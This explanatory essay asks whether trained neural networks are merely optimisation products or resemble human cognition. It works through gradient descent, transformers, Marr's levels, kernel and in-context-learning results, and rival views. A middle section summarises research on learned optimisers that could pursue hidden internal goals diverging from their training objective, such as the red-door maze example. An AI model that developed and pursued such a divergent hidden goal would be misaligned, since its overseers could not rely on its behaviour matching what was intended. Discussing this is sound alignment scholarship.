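# Are neural networks more than optimisation algorithms, and how much do they resemble human cognition?

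## Training, the trained network, and what "like a brain" can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a further small step such as replacing a negative total with zero. These networks are called neural because their units are loosely based on nerve cells. The language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights or more. Engineers use an optimisation algorithm to set these weights instead of choosing them by hand.

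Optimisation means searching for the values that make a chosen score as good as possible. For a neural network, the score is usually the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data, and the search tries to make it small. The search is different from the trained network it finds, and this difference matters when assessing some people's conclusion that a neural network is only an optimisation algorithm and must therefore work quite unlike a human mind. The difference is easiest to see in a network small enough to train on paper.

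### Fitting one weight

For instance, a network might have a single weight w and output y = wx. Its training data consist of one example, in which the input is x = 2 and the correct output is y = 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². The weight starts at 0, so the network outputs 0 and the loss is 36.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w as 8w − 24. At w = 0 the slope is −24, and a negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. Each step subtracts from w the slope times a step size, here 0.1. The first step therefore takes w from 0 to 2.4, and the next steps are as follows.

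| Step | w | Output for x = 2 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 5.952 | 0.0023 | −0.192 |

Each step removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so w approaches 3 without quite reaching it. With a step size of 0.25, w would instead alternate between 0 and 6 forever, and with any larger step size it would move further from 3 each time.

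Once training stops and w is fixed at 3, the network turns an input of x = 5 into an output of 15 with one multiplication. It can't compute a loss, because nobody has supplied a correct answer for x = 5, and it doesn't search for a better w. If someone had found the weight by dividing 6 by 2, the finished function would be the same, y = 3x. The training steps through 2.4 and 2.88 explain how the weight came to be 3, but they aren't part of the calculation that produces 15.

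One training example is not enough to show that 15 is the right answer. The functions x + 4 and x² + 2 also give 6 at x = 2, but they give 9 and 27 at x = 5. All three functions have the same loss on that example, and the choice of y = wx excluded the other two before training began. Performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation, and a low training loss does not guarantee that it will be good.

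Training a large network follows the same rule with many more weights. The loss has a slope for every weight, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together, working from the output layer back to the first. To save time, training usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. The loss no longer has the simple bowl shape of the one-weight case, and two runs that start from different random weights can end in different networks.

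### A language model in outline

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts these to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network first replaces each number with a vector, a list of values (512 in the original transformer) learned during training.

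The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, which yields a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. What the token receives is the sum of the value vectors in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d as the length of a key:

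Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose the token is "bat" and, for simplicity, only two tokens count: "baseball" with a score of 2 and "the" with a score of 0. Softmax gives them shares of about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of what flows into the vector for "bat" comes from "baseball". The vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, but according to Keller and Eisenmann, the animal features may drop out after this step. The shares change with every text, while the weights that produce them stay the same.

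A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own weights. The original transformer had eight in each attention step. The layer's second part, the feed-forward part, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one set of weights, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by another set of weights. After the last layer, a final calculation gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the network again.

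Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses next-token prediction. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger model keeps the transformer design and has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of which are used to process any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A third-party page based on the model's published configuration file, *DeepSeek V4* (2026), lists 61 layers and 128 attention heads, whereas the 2017 translation model had two stacks of six layers.

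Several further stages turn the result into an assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model whose developers publish their data and methods as well as the weights. The report lists pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, a middle stage, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, unlike in the earlier stages, nobody supplies the correct text. The network writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

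*Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and an automatic scorer graded them. The prompts covered mathematics, output in a required data format, office tasks that call for software tools, and multiple-choice questions. The method compares each answer's score with the average of the other 15 and adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. If all 16 scores are the same, the comparison provides nothing to learn from, so the procedure discards the group. In other versions, the scores are based on human raters' judgements. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning to train a network to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer.

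All of this is training. When it ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the network. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, while the input changes as the user types.

### Three questions in one

The claim that a neural network is just an optimisation algorithm, and so unlike a mind, combines three questions: what made the network, what it computes when someone uses it, and whether that computation resembles human thought. The preceding paragraphs mostly answer the first. The second is much harder because nobody wrote the procedure down, and an engineer can print every weight in a network and still not know how it arrives at an answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people define a model's training objective explicitly, whereas its algorithms and internal representations (patterns of activity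 that carry information about something) emerge from training.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a bottle cap to separate the first two questions. A designer searched through possible objects to find one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself searches for nothing. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities and rates them against an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent fits this definition, but they say that image classifiers generally do not. A trained network is an optimiser only if training has produced such a search inside it, in which case it is called a learned optimiser. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a network's behaviour alone cannot show whether it is one.

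The training process still affects how the trained network behaves. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This is presumably because 30 is more common in written text, and next-token prediction shaped the network's weights. Word frequency should not affect counting, so the result is a good reason to study the training objective when predicting a network's mistakes. It is not evidence that the objective plays any part when the trained network runs, just as gradient descent plays no part when y = 3x turns 5 into 15.

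A simple training objective also doesn't imply simple processing. Keller and Eisenmann call that inference a misconception and compare training with evolution, where the simple pressures to survive and reproduce have led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This comparison is enough to refute the inference, but it doesn't establish what any particular network has learned.

### Marr's three levels

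The question of whether networks resemble human thought also needs dividing, because two systems can be alike in one respect and different in another. The usual way to divide it comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires explanations at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the machine solves and why that problem is the appropriate one. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the machine represents its input and output. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

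Marr's example is a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions pick out addition rather than, say, multiplication. The register's procedure is the school method of working from the right-hand digit and carrying when a column exceeds 9, and its parts are wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper solves the same problem and may follow the same procedure, with entirely different parts. A computer that converts the prices to binary before adding them matches the child only at the top level, the problem being solved.

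Two children can also use different procedures to solve the same problem, even though they have the same kind of brain. In *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026) followed 207 Swiss children from the age of four and a half to seven and a half and filmed them doing sums every six months. To add 3 + 2, a child might raise three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then count them all. Another might show both numbers but run through them in one continuous count. The most advanced finger method was to start from three and count "four, five" on two fingers. According to the review *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, children later come to recall many sums from memory and use those to break up harder ones, so that 8 + 6 becomes 8 + 2 + 4.

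All these children say "five". An observer therefore learns little about the procedure from a correct answer and more from mistakes, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. A child who shows each number on a separate hand runs out of fingers at 3 + 8. Evidence of this sort led Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio to abandon their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain used a different one, but they kept their account of the problem.

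Applying the scheme to a language model takes care, especially at the bottom level. Ku and colleagues place the network's units and weights there, as the counterpart of neurons. Keller and Eisenmann also place artificial neurons there, but they include the logic gates of the computer running the network. A network whose units behave rather like neurons could still run on a chip that is nothing like a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) objects that Marr's physical level lumps together a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism and the organism's coupling with its environment. A network might resemble a brain in one of these respects but differ greatly in the others, so the objection that it has no neurons is different from the objection that it has no body.

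Most of the disagreement about human-like thinking concerns the middle level. It is true but nearly uninformative to say that a network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the sequence of multiplications from input to output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls that application of Marr's levels trivial, since it leaves out what the vectors stand for and what procedure the multiplications carry out. A transformer that has learned to add and one that has memorised a table of sums both only multiply matrices, and telling them apart takes experiments. Recordings of activity are not enough by themselves, in networks or in brains. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from the behaviour of neurons, at least until one knows what information the system has to represent and what it has to do with it.

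## Five answers to the question

Researchers agree on how gradient descent sets a network's weights, but disagree about what kind of thing the trained network is and how much it resembles a mind. Most of their answers fall into five positions, some of which are compatible. For example, a person could hold that brains and networks are both fitted functions, and also that different pressures have shaped them.

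### A fitted function and nothing more

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has described deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, as curve fitting. The programmer Zack Davis defends a similar view in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. He replaces "neural networks" with a clumsier phrase in the title because he thinks the usual vocabulary, especially "training", makes people imagine a wild animal that might turn on its keeper.

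He argues that without that vocabulary, a neural network is just a flexible curve and a method for adjusting it. If the units replace negative totals with zero, the network can only produce functions made of straight pieces. Two units are enough for max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1), which is flat up to x = 0, climbs to a peak of 1 at x = 1 and then falls at the same rate. More units allow more pieces, and enough pieces can closely match almost any curve. The softmax in a transformer makes the pieces curved, but the argument is the same.

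Davis's main example is a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. It builds on an older method, Q-learning, which uses a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry is an estimate of the score that will follow. The table fails for a game like Pong because the positions of the two paddles and the position and speed of the ball almost never repeat exactly, so the player is almost always in a situation it has no experience of. The 2013 system replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar situations. Davis finds this account much less alarming than one about digital brains teaching themselves to play.

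Others apply the same view to language. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave it a popular name when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together from statistics without reference to meaning. The ethicist David Leslie, quoted by Keller and Eisenmann, wrote in 2023 that these models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". He concluded that they lack the basic capacity for meaning. A related worry, and one of Pearl's main themes, is that a system that has only learned which things occur together may not be able to tell whether one causes the other. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one.

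The main objection is that the description leaves out how the network computes its function. One reader of Davis's post suggested calling networks "approximative function calculators", since some internal process has to turn the input into the output. The reader added that a good process for a game like chess would probably look ahead. A conventional chess program also computes a function from positions to moves, by searching through possible continuations. Calling something a function therefore doesn't rule out that it searches, reasons or follows rules.

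Davis accepts this. He can't rule out that a fitted function contains an agent, but he thinks it more likely that somebody will deliberately build an agent with fitted functions as parts. In the Go program AlphaGo, for example, one network suggests moves, another estimates who is winning, and a separate search program uses both. He also quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compares expecting hidden agents to believing that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

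That reply replaces a claim about what networks are with a way to predict them, which is to look at the training data and expect the network to do something similar. This is useful, but another commenter points out that no theory predicts which of the many functions that fit the data a network will learn, and gives two examples. In the first, a network must learn to tell whether an odd number of certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain a 1, from data that include a few errors. A tiny circuit can compute the answer, but networks need enormous resources to learn it. In the second, a network must predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists looked for the regularities for decades without success, but networks learned to make the prediction. A reply in the same discussion suggests that the first problem may be harder than it sounds, because each error reverses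 the answer, and that the second may be easier, because evolution had to solve it. This explanation may be right, but it was offered after the results were known.

The position is therefore well supported as a claim about the form of the network, but much less so as a claim about minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two arguments that language models have no mental states, one based on where their behaviour comes from and the other on how easily it breaks down. It finds that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume what they set out to prove. The argument that a network "only fits a function" also assumes its conclusion unless someone shows that minds do something else.

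### The brain as a fitted function

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, accept that neural networks are fitted functions and argue that the brain is one too. By their figures, each cubic millimetre of cortex contains around 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million adjustable values, and the whole brain has over 100 trillion. They argue that experience adjusts these values much as natural selection adjusts a species to its habitat, without the brain having to discover the rules behind what it perceives.

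Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation (predicting new cases that lie among those already seen) and extrapolation (predicting cases beyond them). To illustrate the difference, they trained a network of about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, with x between −5 and 5. They then tested it with x between −15 and 15. Its predictions for new points fell on the curve within the trained range but were wrong outside it, although anyone who had recognised the wave could have continued the curve.

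They then trained the same design on 30,000 points from the full range, but this time the data followed the sine wave only in the middle and an arbitrary path on either side. The network accurately predicted 30,000 new points across the whole range, while the formula for a sine wave would have worked only in the middle. Hasson and colleagues think the world is more like this second case. If so, a brain with wide experience would do better to interpolate than to look for a simple formula, and new cases would usually fall between ones it had already met.

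Face recognition is one of their real examples. A network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people could also distinguish people who weren't in its training data, and it scored between 95% and 99% on common tests. Hasson and colleagues expect the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western faces. People are also worse at recognising faces from groups they rarely meet. A typical person knows about 5,000 faces, and the authors predict that a network trained on that many would perform more like a person than one trained on millions.

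Fitting doesn't always work. They say it needs a world with stable structure, dense and wide experience of that world, enough capacity, a suitable objective, and some constraint against needlessly complex solutions. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2016) shows the need for structure most clearly. They trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels, and it memorised nearly all of them but could not label new images. When the labels matched what the images showed, the same network again learned nearly all the training images, and it also labelled new ones well.

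One objection is that people do extrapolate. A child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers longer than any she has seen, which is hard to explain as averaging over past sums. Hasson and colleagues concede that networks fall short on some high-level tasks, and mainly reply that wide experience makes extrapolation less necessary. But "within the range of experience" has a clear meaning for points on a line and not for sentences. Without a way to measure the range, a defender could call every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation.

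They also limit the resemblance they claim to how artificial and biological networks find solutions and what kind of solutions they find. They list many differences between the two, including the variety of real neurons, specialised structures such as the hippocampus, and most artificial networks' lack of a body. A language model predicts from the preceding words alone, whereas a child can also see, act and respond to other people. If they are right, saying "it's only fitting" doesn't distinguish artificial networks from brains, but the two could still have fitted very different functions.

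### A simple goal with complicated results

A fitted function could be anything from a lookup table to an elaborate procedure, and we can't tell which from the simplicity of next-token prediction. The reason, which Keller and Eisenmann credit to Hussain and colleagues (2025), is that a simple objective can give rise to complicated intermediate ones that help achieve it. For instance, working out who committed the crime helps in predicting the last line of a detective story.

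Keller and Eisenmann also argue that mental abilities come in degrees and vary between people, so they reject the assumption that a system either has an ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. Under that assumption, a single task that people pass and a model fails would prove that the model can't reason at all. They instead want researchers to examine a model's successes as well as its failures, because neither is conclusive alone.

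Much of the argument about simple goals depends on the comparison with evolution. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* sets out this comparison before criticising one use of it. Genes correspond to weights, the environment in which a species evolved to the training data, and natural selection to gradient descent. Both processes keep small changes that improve a score, and both can produce something that does badly when conditions change, as a taste for rich food does once food is plentiful.

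That evolution produced minds doesn't show that such an outcome is likely, since the same criterion also produced grass. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the analogy themselves, note that plants only carry out responses that evolution selected in advance, and say they don't expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. Whether a simple goal leads to something like grass or something like a person depends on the environment, what the organism is made of and the path selection happened to take. For networks, the corresponding factors are the data, the design and the course of training, and the analogy offers little information about them.

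The unfinished post argues that the analogy fails because of the design. A gene can act many times during an organism's life, and one mutation can add a structure that keeps interacting with its surroundings. Evolution can therefore produce loops fairly easily, and a search usually needs a loop to propose an option, score it and try again. A transformer uses each layer's weights at only one stage of a forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. To repeat a step within that pass, it would need a copy of that step in another layer. The post also argues that gradient descent would struggle to build these copies because it improves each weight separately.

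The point about layers describes a real difference, but the argument goes too far. Gradient descent works out a slope for each weight separately but changes all the weights together at every step, so many small changes can build up into a joint structure. A language model also runs the same weights again for every token it writes, with its earlier output as part of the new input, which forms a loop through the text. The author had once dropped the argument after finding work in which small transformers learned a form of gradient descent, but took it up again after judging the set-up too artificial.

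Another difference is that a language model trains on text written by intelligent beings, while early evolution had no examples of intelligent behaviour to copy. Training on this text could help a network develop humanlike procedures, since such procedures often predict what a person will write next, but it could also let the network succeed by copying surface patterns. Researchers need evidence from inside networks to tell which has happened.

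### Optimisers that training might produce

Training might produce a network that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on an internal objective. Such a learned optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, would make the original question harder to answer. Programmers choose the loss but not the internal objective. Training favours whatever internal objective leads to good results on the training data.

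The goal a network learns can differ from the goal it was trained for without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might navigate just as skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

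Whether training will produce such a network depends on where it is cheaper to do the work. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network for that game has no use for search. Chess has far too many positions for a list of rules, and the strongest programs when Hubinger and colleagues were writing in 2019 searched during play. They describe the trade-off with a small model. Let P be the total effort that goes into training, and let N be the number of different situations, each requiring different behaviour. Let x be the amount of searching that the trained network does in each situation, and f(x) the training effort needed to make it capable of that much. The remaining effort is divided among the N situations, so training should favour the x that makes this total as large as possible:

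(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1, and the total is 50.5, compared with 50 for a network that doesn't search, so search hardly matters. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, and search doubles the total from 5 to 10. Search helps more here because the network can apply the same ability in every situation, while it needs a separate ready-made response for each one.

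The authors call this a toy model. Its least realistic assumption, that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, is plainly false for language. They give other reasons why search might appear. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so training that favours compact solutions may favour search. Larger networks can represent more procedures, including ones that search. Predicting people, who often plan, may also require machinery that a network could use for its own planning. But gradient descent has to reach a solution through small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve the network's output. The authors thought most networks of the time were collections of heuristics, rules of thumb that give the right output on many inputs without computing the general answer.

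Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post by the researcher Beren Millidge, gives names to the two places where the work can happen. Direct optimisation chooses an output by comparing candidates against an objective at the moment of use. Amortised optimisation learns in advance a mapping from inputs to good outputs, so that no comparison is needed at the moment of use. A navigation app that compares routes for each journey optimises directly. A taxi driver who has driven the city for years and simply knows the way has amortised the cost of finding it. In symbols, for an input x, a possible output y and a loss L:

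- **Direct:** find the y that makes L(x, y) smallest, and repeat this for every new x.
- **Amortised:** find, once, the weights that make the average loss of f(x) smallest over the training data, and from then on just compute f(x).

A reader's comment gives an example with language models. A developer who has a program that scores answers can generate many answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. The developer can instead use the scores to train the model until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation. Training takes more computation in advance but less for each question.

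Millidge classes almost all neural networks, including language models, as products of amortised optimisation, and he expects them to behave differently from direct optimisers. A direct optimiser given the rules of chess and enough computing time can find moves that nobody has played before, whereas an amortised player needs millions of games to learn from and will stay fairly close to what they contained. He thinks that people do both, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important enough.

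The question about learned optimisers then becomes whether amortised training can create direct optimisation inside the network. Millidge thinks this is hard in current designs, because a forward pass has a fixed length and can't branch or repeat itself as a long search would. He says he is uncertain and that larger or different networks might change this. He also treats chain of thought as a basic form of direct optimisation, since the model can use what it has already written.

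A commenter replied that nobody knows what a direct optimiser needs. The idea that it must loop comes from conventional search programs, and a network may be able to search in other ways. The reply is persuasive for small searches, since one layer could score five candidates side by side and the next could pass on the best without a loop. It is less persuasive for a search in which each step depends on the result of the last, because the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. Another commenter warned that a network can seem to pursue a goal because it has learned suitable heuristics, without searching. Determining whether a network searches or relies on heuristics requires looking inside it, and some researchers have reported signs of planning there.

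### Capable but unlike us

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees that networks are capable but doubts that they are much like people. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) compares language models to ghosts, imperfect copies distilled from the documents people have left behind. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy reasons that evolution shaped animal brains, whereas developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet. The two start from different points in the space of possible intelligences, although he thinks developers can and should make their models somewhat more like animals over time.

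The position is consistent with the argument about simple goals. Complicated processing can develop under any sufficiently demanding pressure, but different pressures should favour different processing. An animal has to stay alive in a body, among rivals, from its first day, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and later to score well on tasks such as mathematics problems. There is no obvious reason why these pressures should produce the same strengths, weaknesses or motives.

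Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, objected to treating pre-training as a stand-in for evolution. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, on the blog thezvi, he pointed out that evolution has to pass everything through about 3 gigabytes of DNA. It therefore can't hand down much knowledge and instead provides a method for acquiring it, while pre-training puts the knowledge itself into the weights. Karpathy agreed that DNA is a remarkable compression and includes methods of learning, but replied that the purpose is to build something useful, and ghosts are what developers know how to build. His reply answers a practical question, but accepting Patel's point also strengthens Karpathy's own position, since it adds another difference between networks and animals.

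A more serious objection is that different histories can lead to similar solutions when the problem is the same. Karpathy himself suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Planes don't flap, and no plane evolved, but both planes and birds stay up because their wings push air downwards. In Marr's terms, two systems with different origins can solve the same problem and may even use the same procedure. A network's origin is a reason to expect differences but can't show where they are.

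Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Many developers consider language models the best proof of this, but Sutton does not. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025) reports that Karpathy agrees with part of Sutton's criticism, because people select the data, write example answers and design the rewards, so language models contain much human judgement. Sutton would prefer systems that learn from their own interaction with the world, as he believes animals do. Karpathy answers that no animal starts from nothing, since evolution has already set up much of its brain. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could not have learned by twitching at random.

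The computer scientist Yann LeCun also thinks that language models are missing something essential, but for him the missing parts are a model of the physical world, learned largely from sensory data such as video, and the ability to plan with it. All three see large differences between language models and animals. Sutton and LeCun conclude that researchers should build something else, while Karpathy regards today's models as a useful kind of intelligence in their own right.

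### What each position predicts for larger networks

Some of these authors make predictions about scale. Hasson and colleagues expect better networks to be limited only by the range of their training data and the difficulty of the task. Hubinger and colleagues think greater capacity makes learned optimisers more likely, provided the task rewards them. Millidge expects amortised systems to improve gradually, with diminishing returns, and to stay close to their data. The other entries in the table are inferences from the arguments above, not the authors' own forecasts.

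| Position | What to expect from larger networks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fitted function and nothing more | A closer fit to the training data, with continued failures on unfamiliar inputs | A network that applies a general procedure correctly far outside its training data |
| The brain is a fitted function too | More humanlike performance as the data cover more of human experience | Persistent differences from people even when the experience is comparable |
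| A simple goal can build complicated processing | Some elaborate procedures, but no forecast of which ones or when | Successes that all turn out to be memorised or based on surface patterns |
| Optimisation may produce another optimiser | More internal search, especially on varied tasks that reward planning | Only heuristics inside large networks, even on tasks where search would help |
| Capable but unlike us | Growing ability with an unhuman pattern of strengths and mistakes, unless training changes | Procedures and mistakes that become humanlike through scale alone |

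## What mathematics shows about trained networks

Two of the five positions start from the claim that a neural network is a fitted function. Mathematicians have made that claim precise, and the precise version rules out less than people tend to assume when they say a network is "only" a fitted function.

### Networks can fit almost any function

Around 1989, several mathematicians proved versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. They showed that for any continuous function (one with no sudden jumps) on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single layer between input and output stays within that margin of the function across the whole range.

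A network with ten units that replace negative totals with zero can match the curve x² to within 0.0025 between 0 and 1, by joining points on the curve with ten straight pieces. With a hundred units, the largest error falls to 0.000025. Beyond x = 1, the last piece continues in a straight line, so at x = 2 the ten-unit network outputs 2.9 instead of 4.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show how to find them, and the network may have to be impractically large. Domingos (2020) notes in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that deep networks can represent some functions exponentially more compactly than shallow ones. He adds that whether a network learns a function it could represent depends on the learning algorithm.

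Calling a network "only a function approximator" therefore rules out very little about what it could do. If a brain's signals to the muscles over the next second depend continuously on its current state and sensory input, some network can approximate that relationship. The ability to approximate continuous functions isn't a sign of intelligence either, since polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x) also have it.

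### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Domingos makes a more specific claim. He proves that a network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a method that answers a new question by comparing it with the training examples. Its output for an input x has the form

y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar x is to each training input. Each a sets how strongly its training example raises or lowers the output, and b is the output before training.

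The one-weight network y = wx shows how this works. It learned from a single example, an input of 2 with the answer 6, and then gave 15 for an input of 5. A small increase in w raises the output for 5 by five times that increase and the output for 2 by twice that increase. Domingos measures the similarity of the two inputs by multiplying these sensitivities, which gives 10. Each training step contributes a correction equal to the step size, 0.1, times twice the remaining error. The first correction is 0.1 × 2 × 6 = 1.2, followed by 0.24, 0.048 and so on, for a total of 1.5. Multiplying the similarity by the total correction gives the network's answer, 10 × 1.5 = 15.

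In this network the sensitivities never change. In a network with more layers they depend on the current weights, so Domingos adds up their products over the whole course of training, from the first weights to the last. He calls the result the path kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The gradient ∇y(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each weight. Two inputs count as similar if, during training, the same weight changes tended to move both outputs in the same direction.

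Domingos concludes that deep networks largely memorise their data and use it directly for prediction. He doubts that they discover new representations, and he thinks the result helps explain why they can fail on inputs far from any training example. But the kernel's dependence on the training path weakens this reading, because training changes which inputs count as similar. Take a small network with two inputs and the output y = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), starting with v = 1 and u₁ = u₂ = 0. The input (1, 1) is then equally similar to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a score of 1 for each. Suppose x₁ predicts the answer and training raises u₁ to 2, while the other weights, for simplicity, stay the same. The similarity of (1, 1) to (1, 0) is now 5, but its similarity to (0, 1) is still 1. The path kernel therefore includes what the network has learned about which feature matters.

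Domingos himself notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs yet close together by this measure. Treating all peaks alike differs considerably from looking up the nearest stored example. The theorem also covers every differentiable model trained this way, so it applies equally to the network that memorised shuffled image labels and to the one that learned the real labels and went on to label new images well. The theorem therefore can't show which of them has only memorised.

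The name "kernel machine" also fits only loosely. In an ordinary kernel machine the a's are fixed before a new input arrives, whereas in the theorem they depend on that input. Domingos acknowledges this but thinks the a's play much the same role. The proof also assumes the training steps are vanishingly small. He considers this a good approximation to normal practice and leaves open how far the result holds outside it.

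### A step of gradient descent inside one layer

A language model can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, even with its weights fixed. If the prompt lists a few words in lower case, each followed by the same word in capitals, the model will usually capitalise the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the model carries out gradient descent on the examples. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of this process.

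Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x_q, and the task is to find a weight w for which y = wx. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is −Σ yᵢxᵢ when w = 0. One step of size η from there takes the weight to η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is then

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q)

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each value by its query-key score, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q). If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the ηyᵢ and the query is x_q, this is the same formula.

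With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a query of 3, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer computes the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and outputs 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6 without ever working out w. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so their step size would be 0.4.)

The answer is exactly right for y = 2x only because the step size happens to suit these inputs. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step size would raise the weight to 4 and give an answer of 12 instead of 6. A layer that takes one step needs a step size that works well on average for the problems it will receive.

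The derivation proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random problems of this kind, typically with ten examples of ten input numbers each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched those in the derivation. When the inputs were larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and were described well by a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

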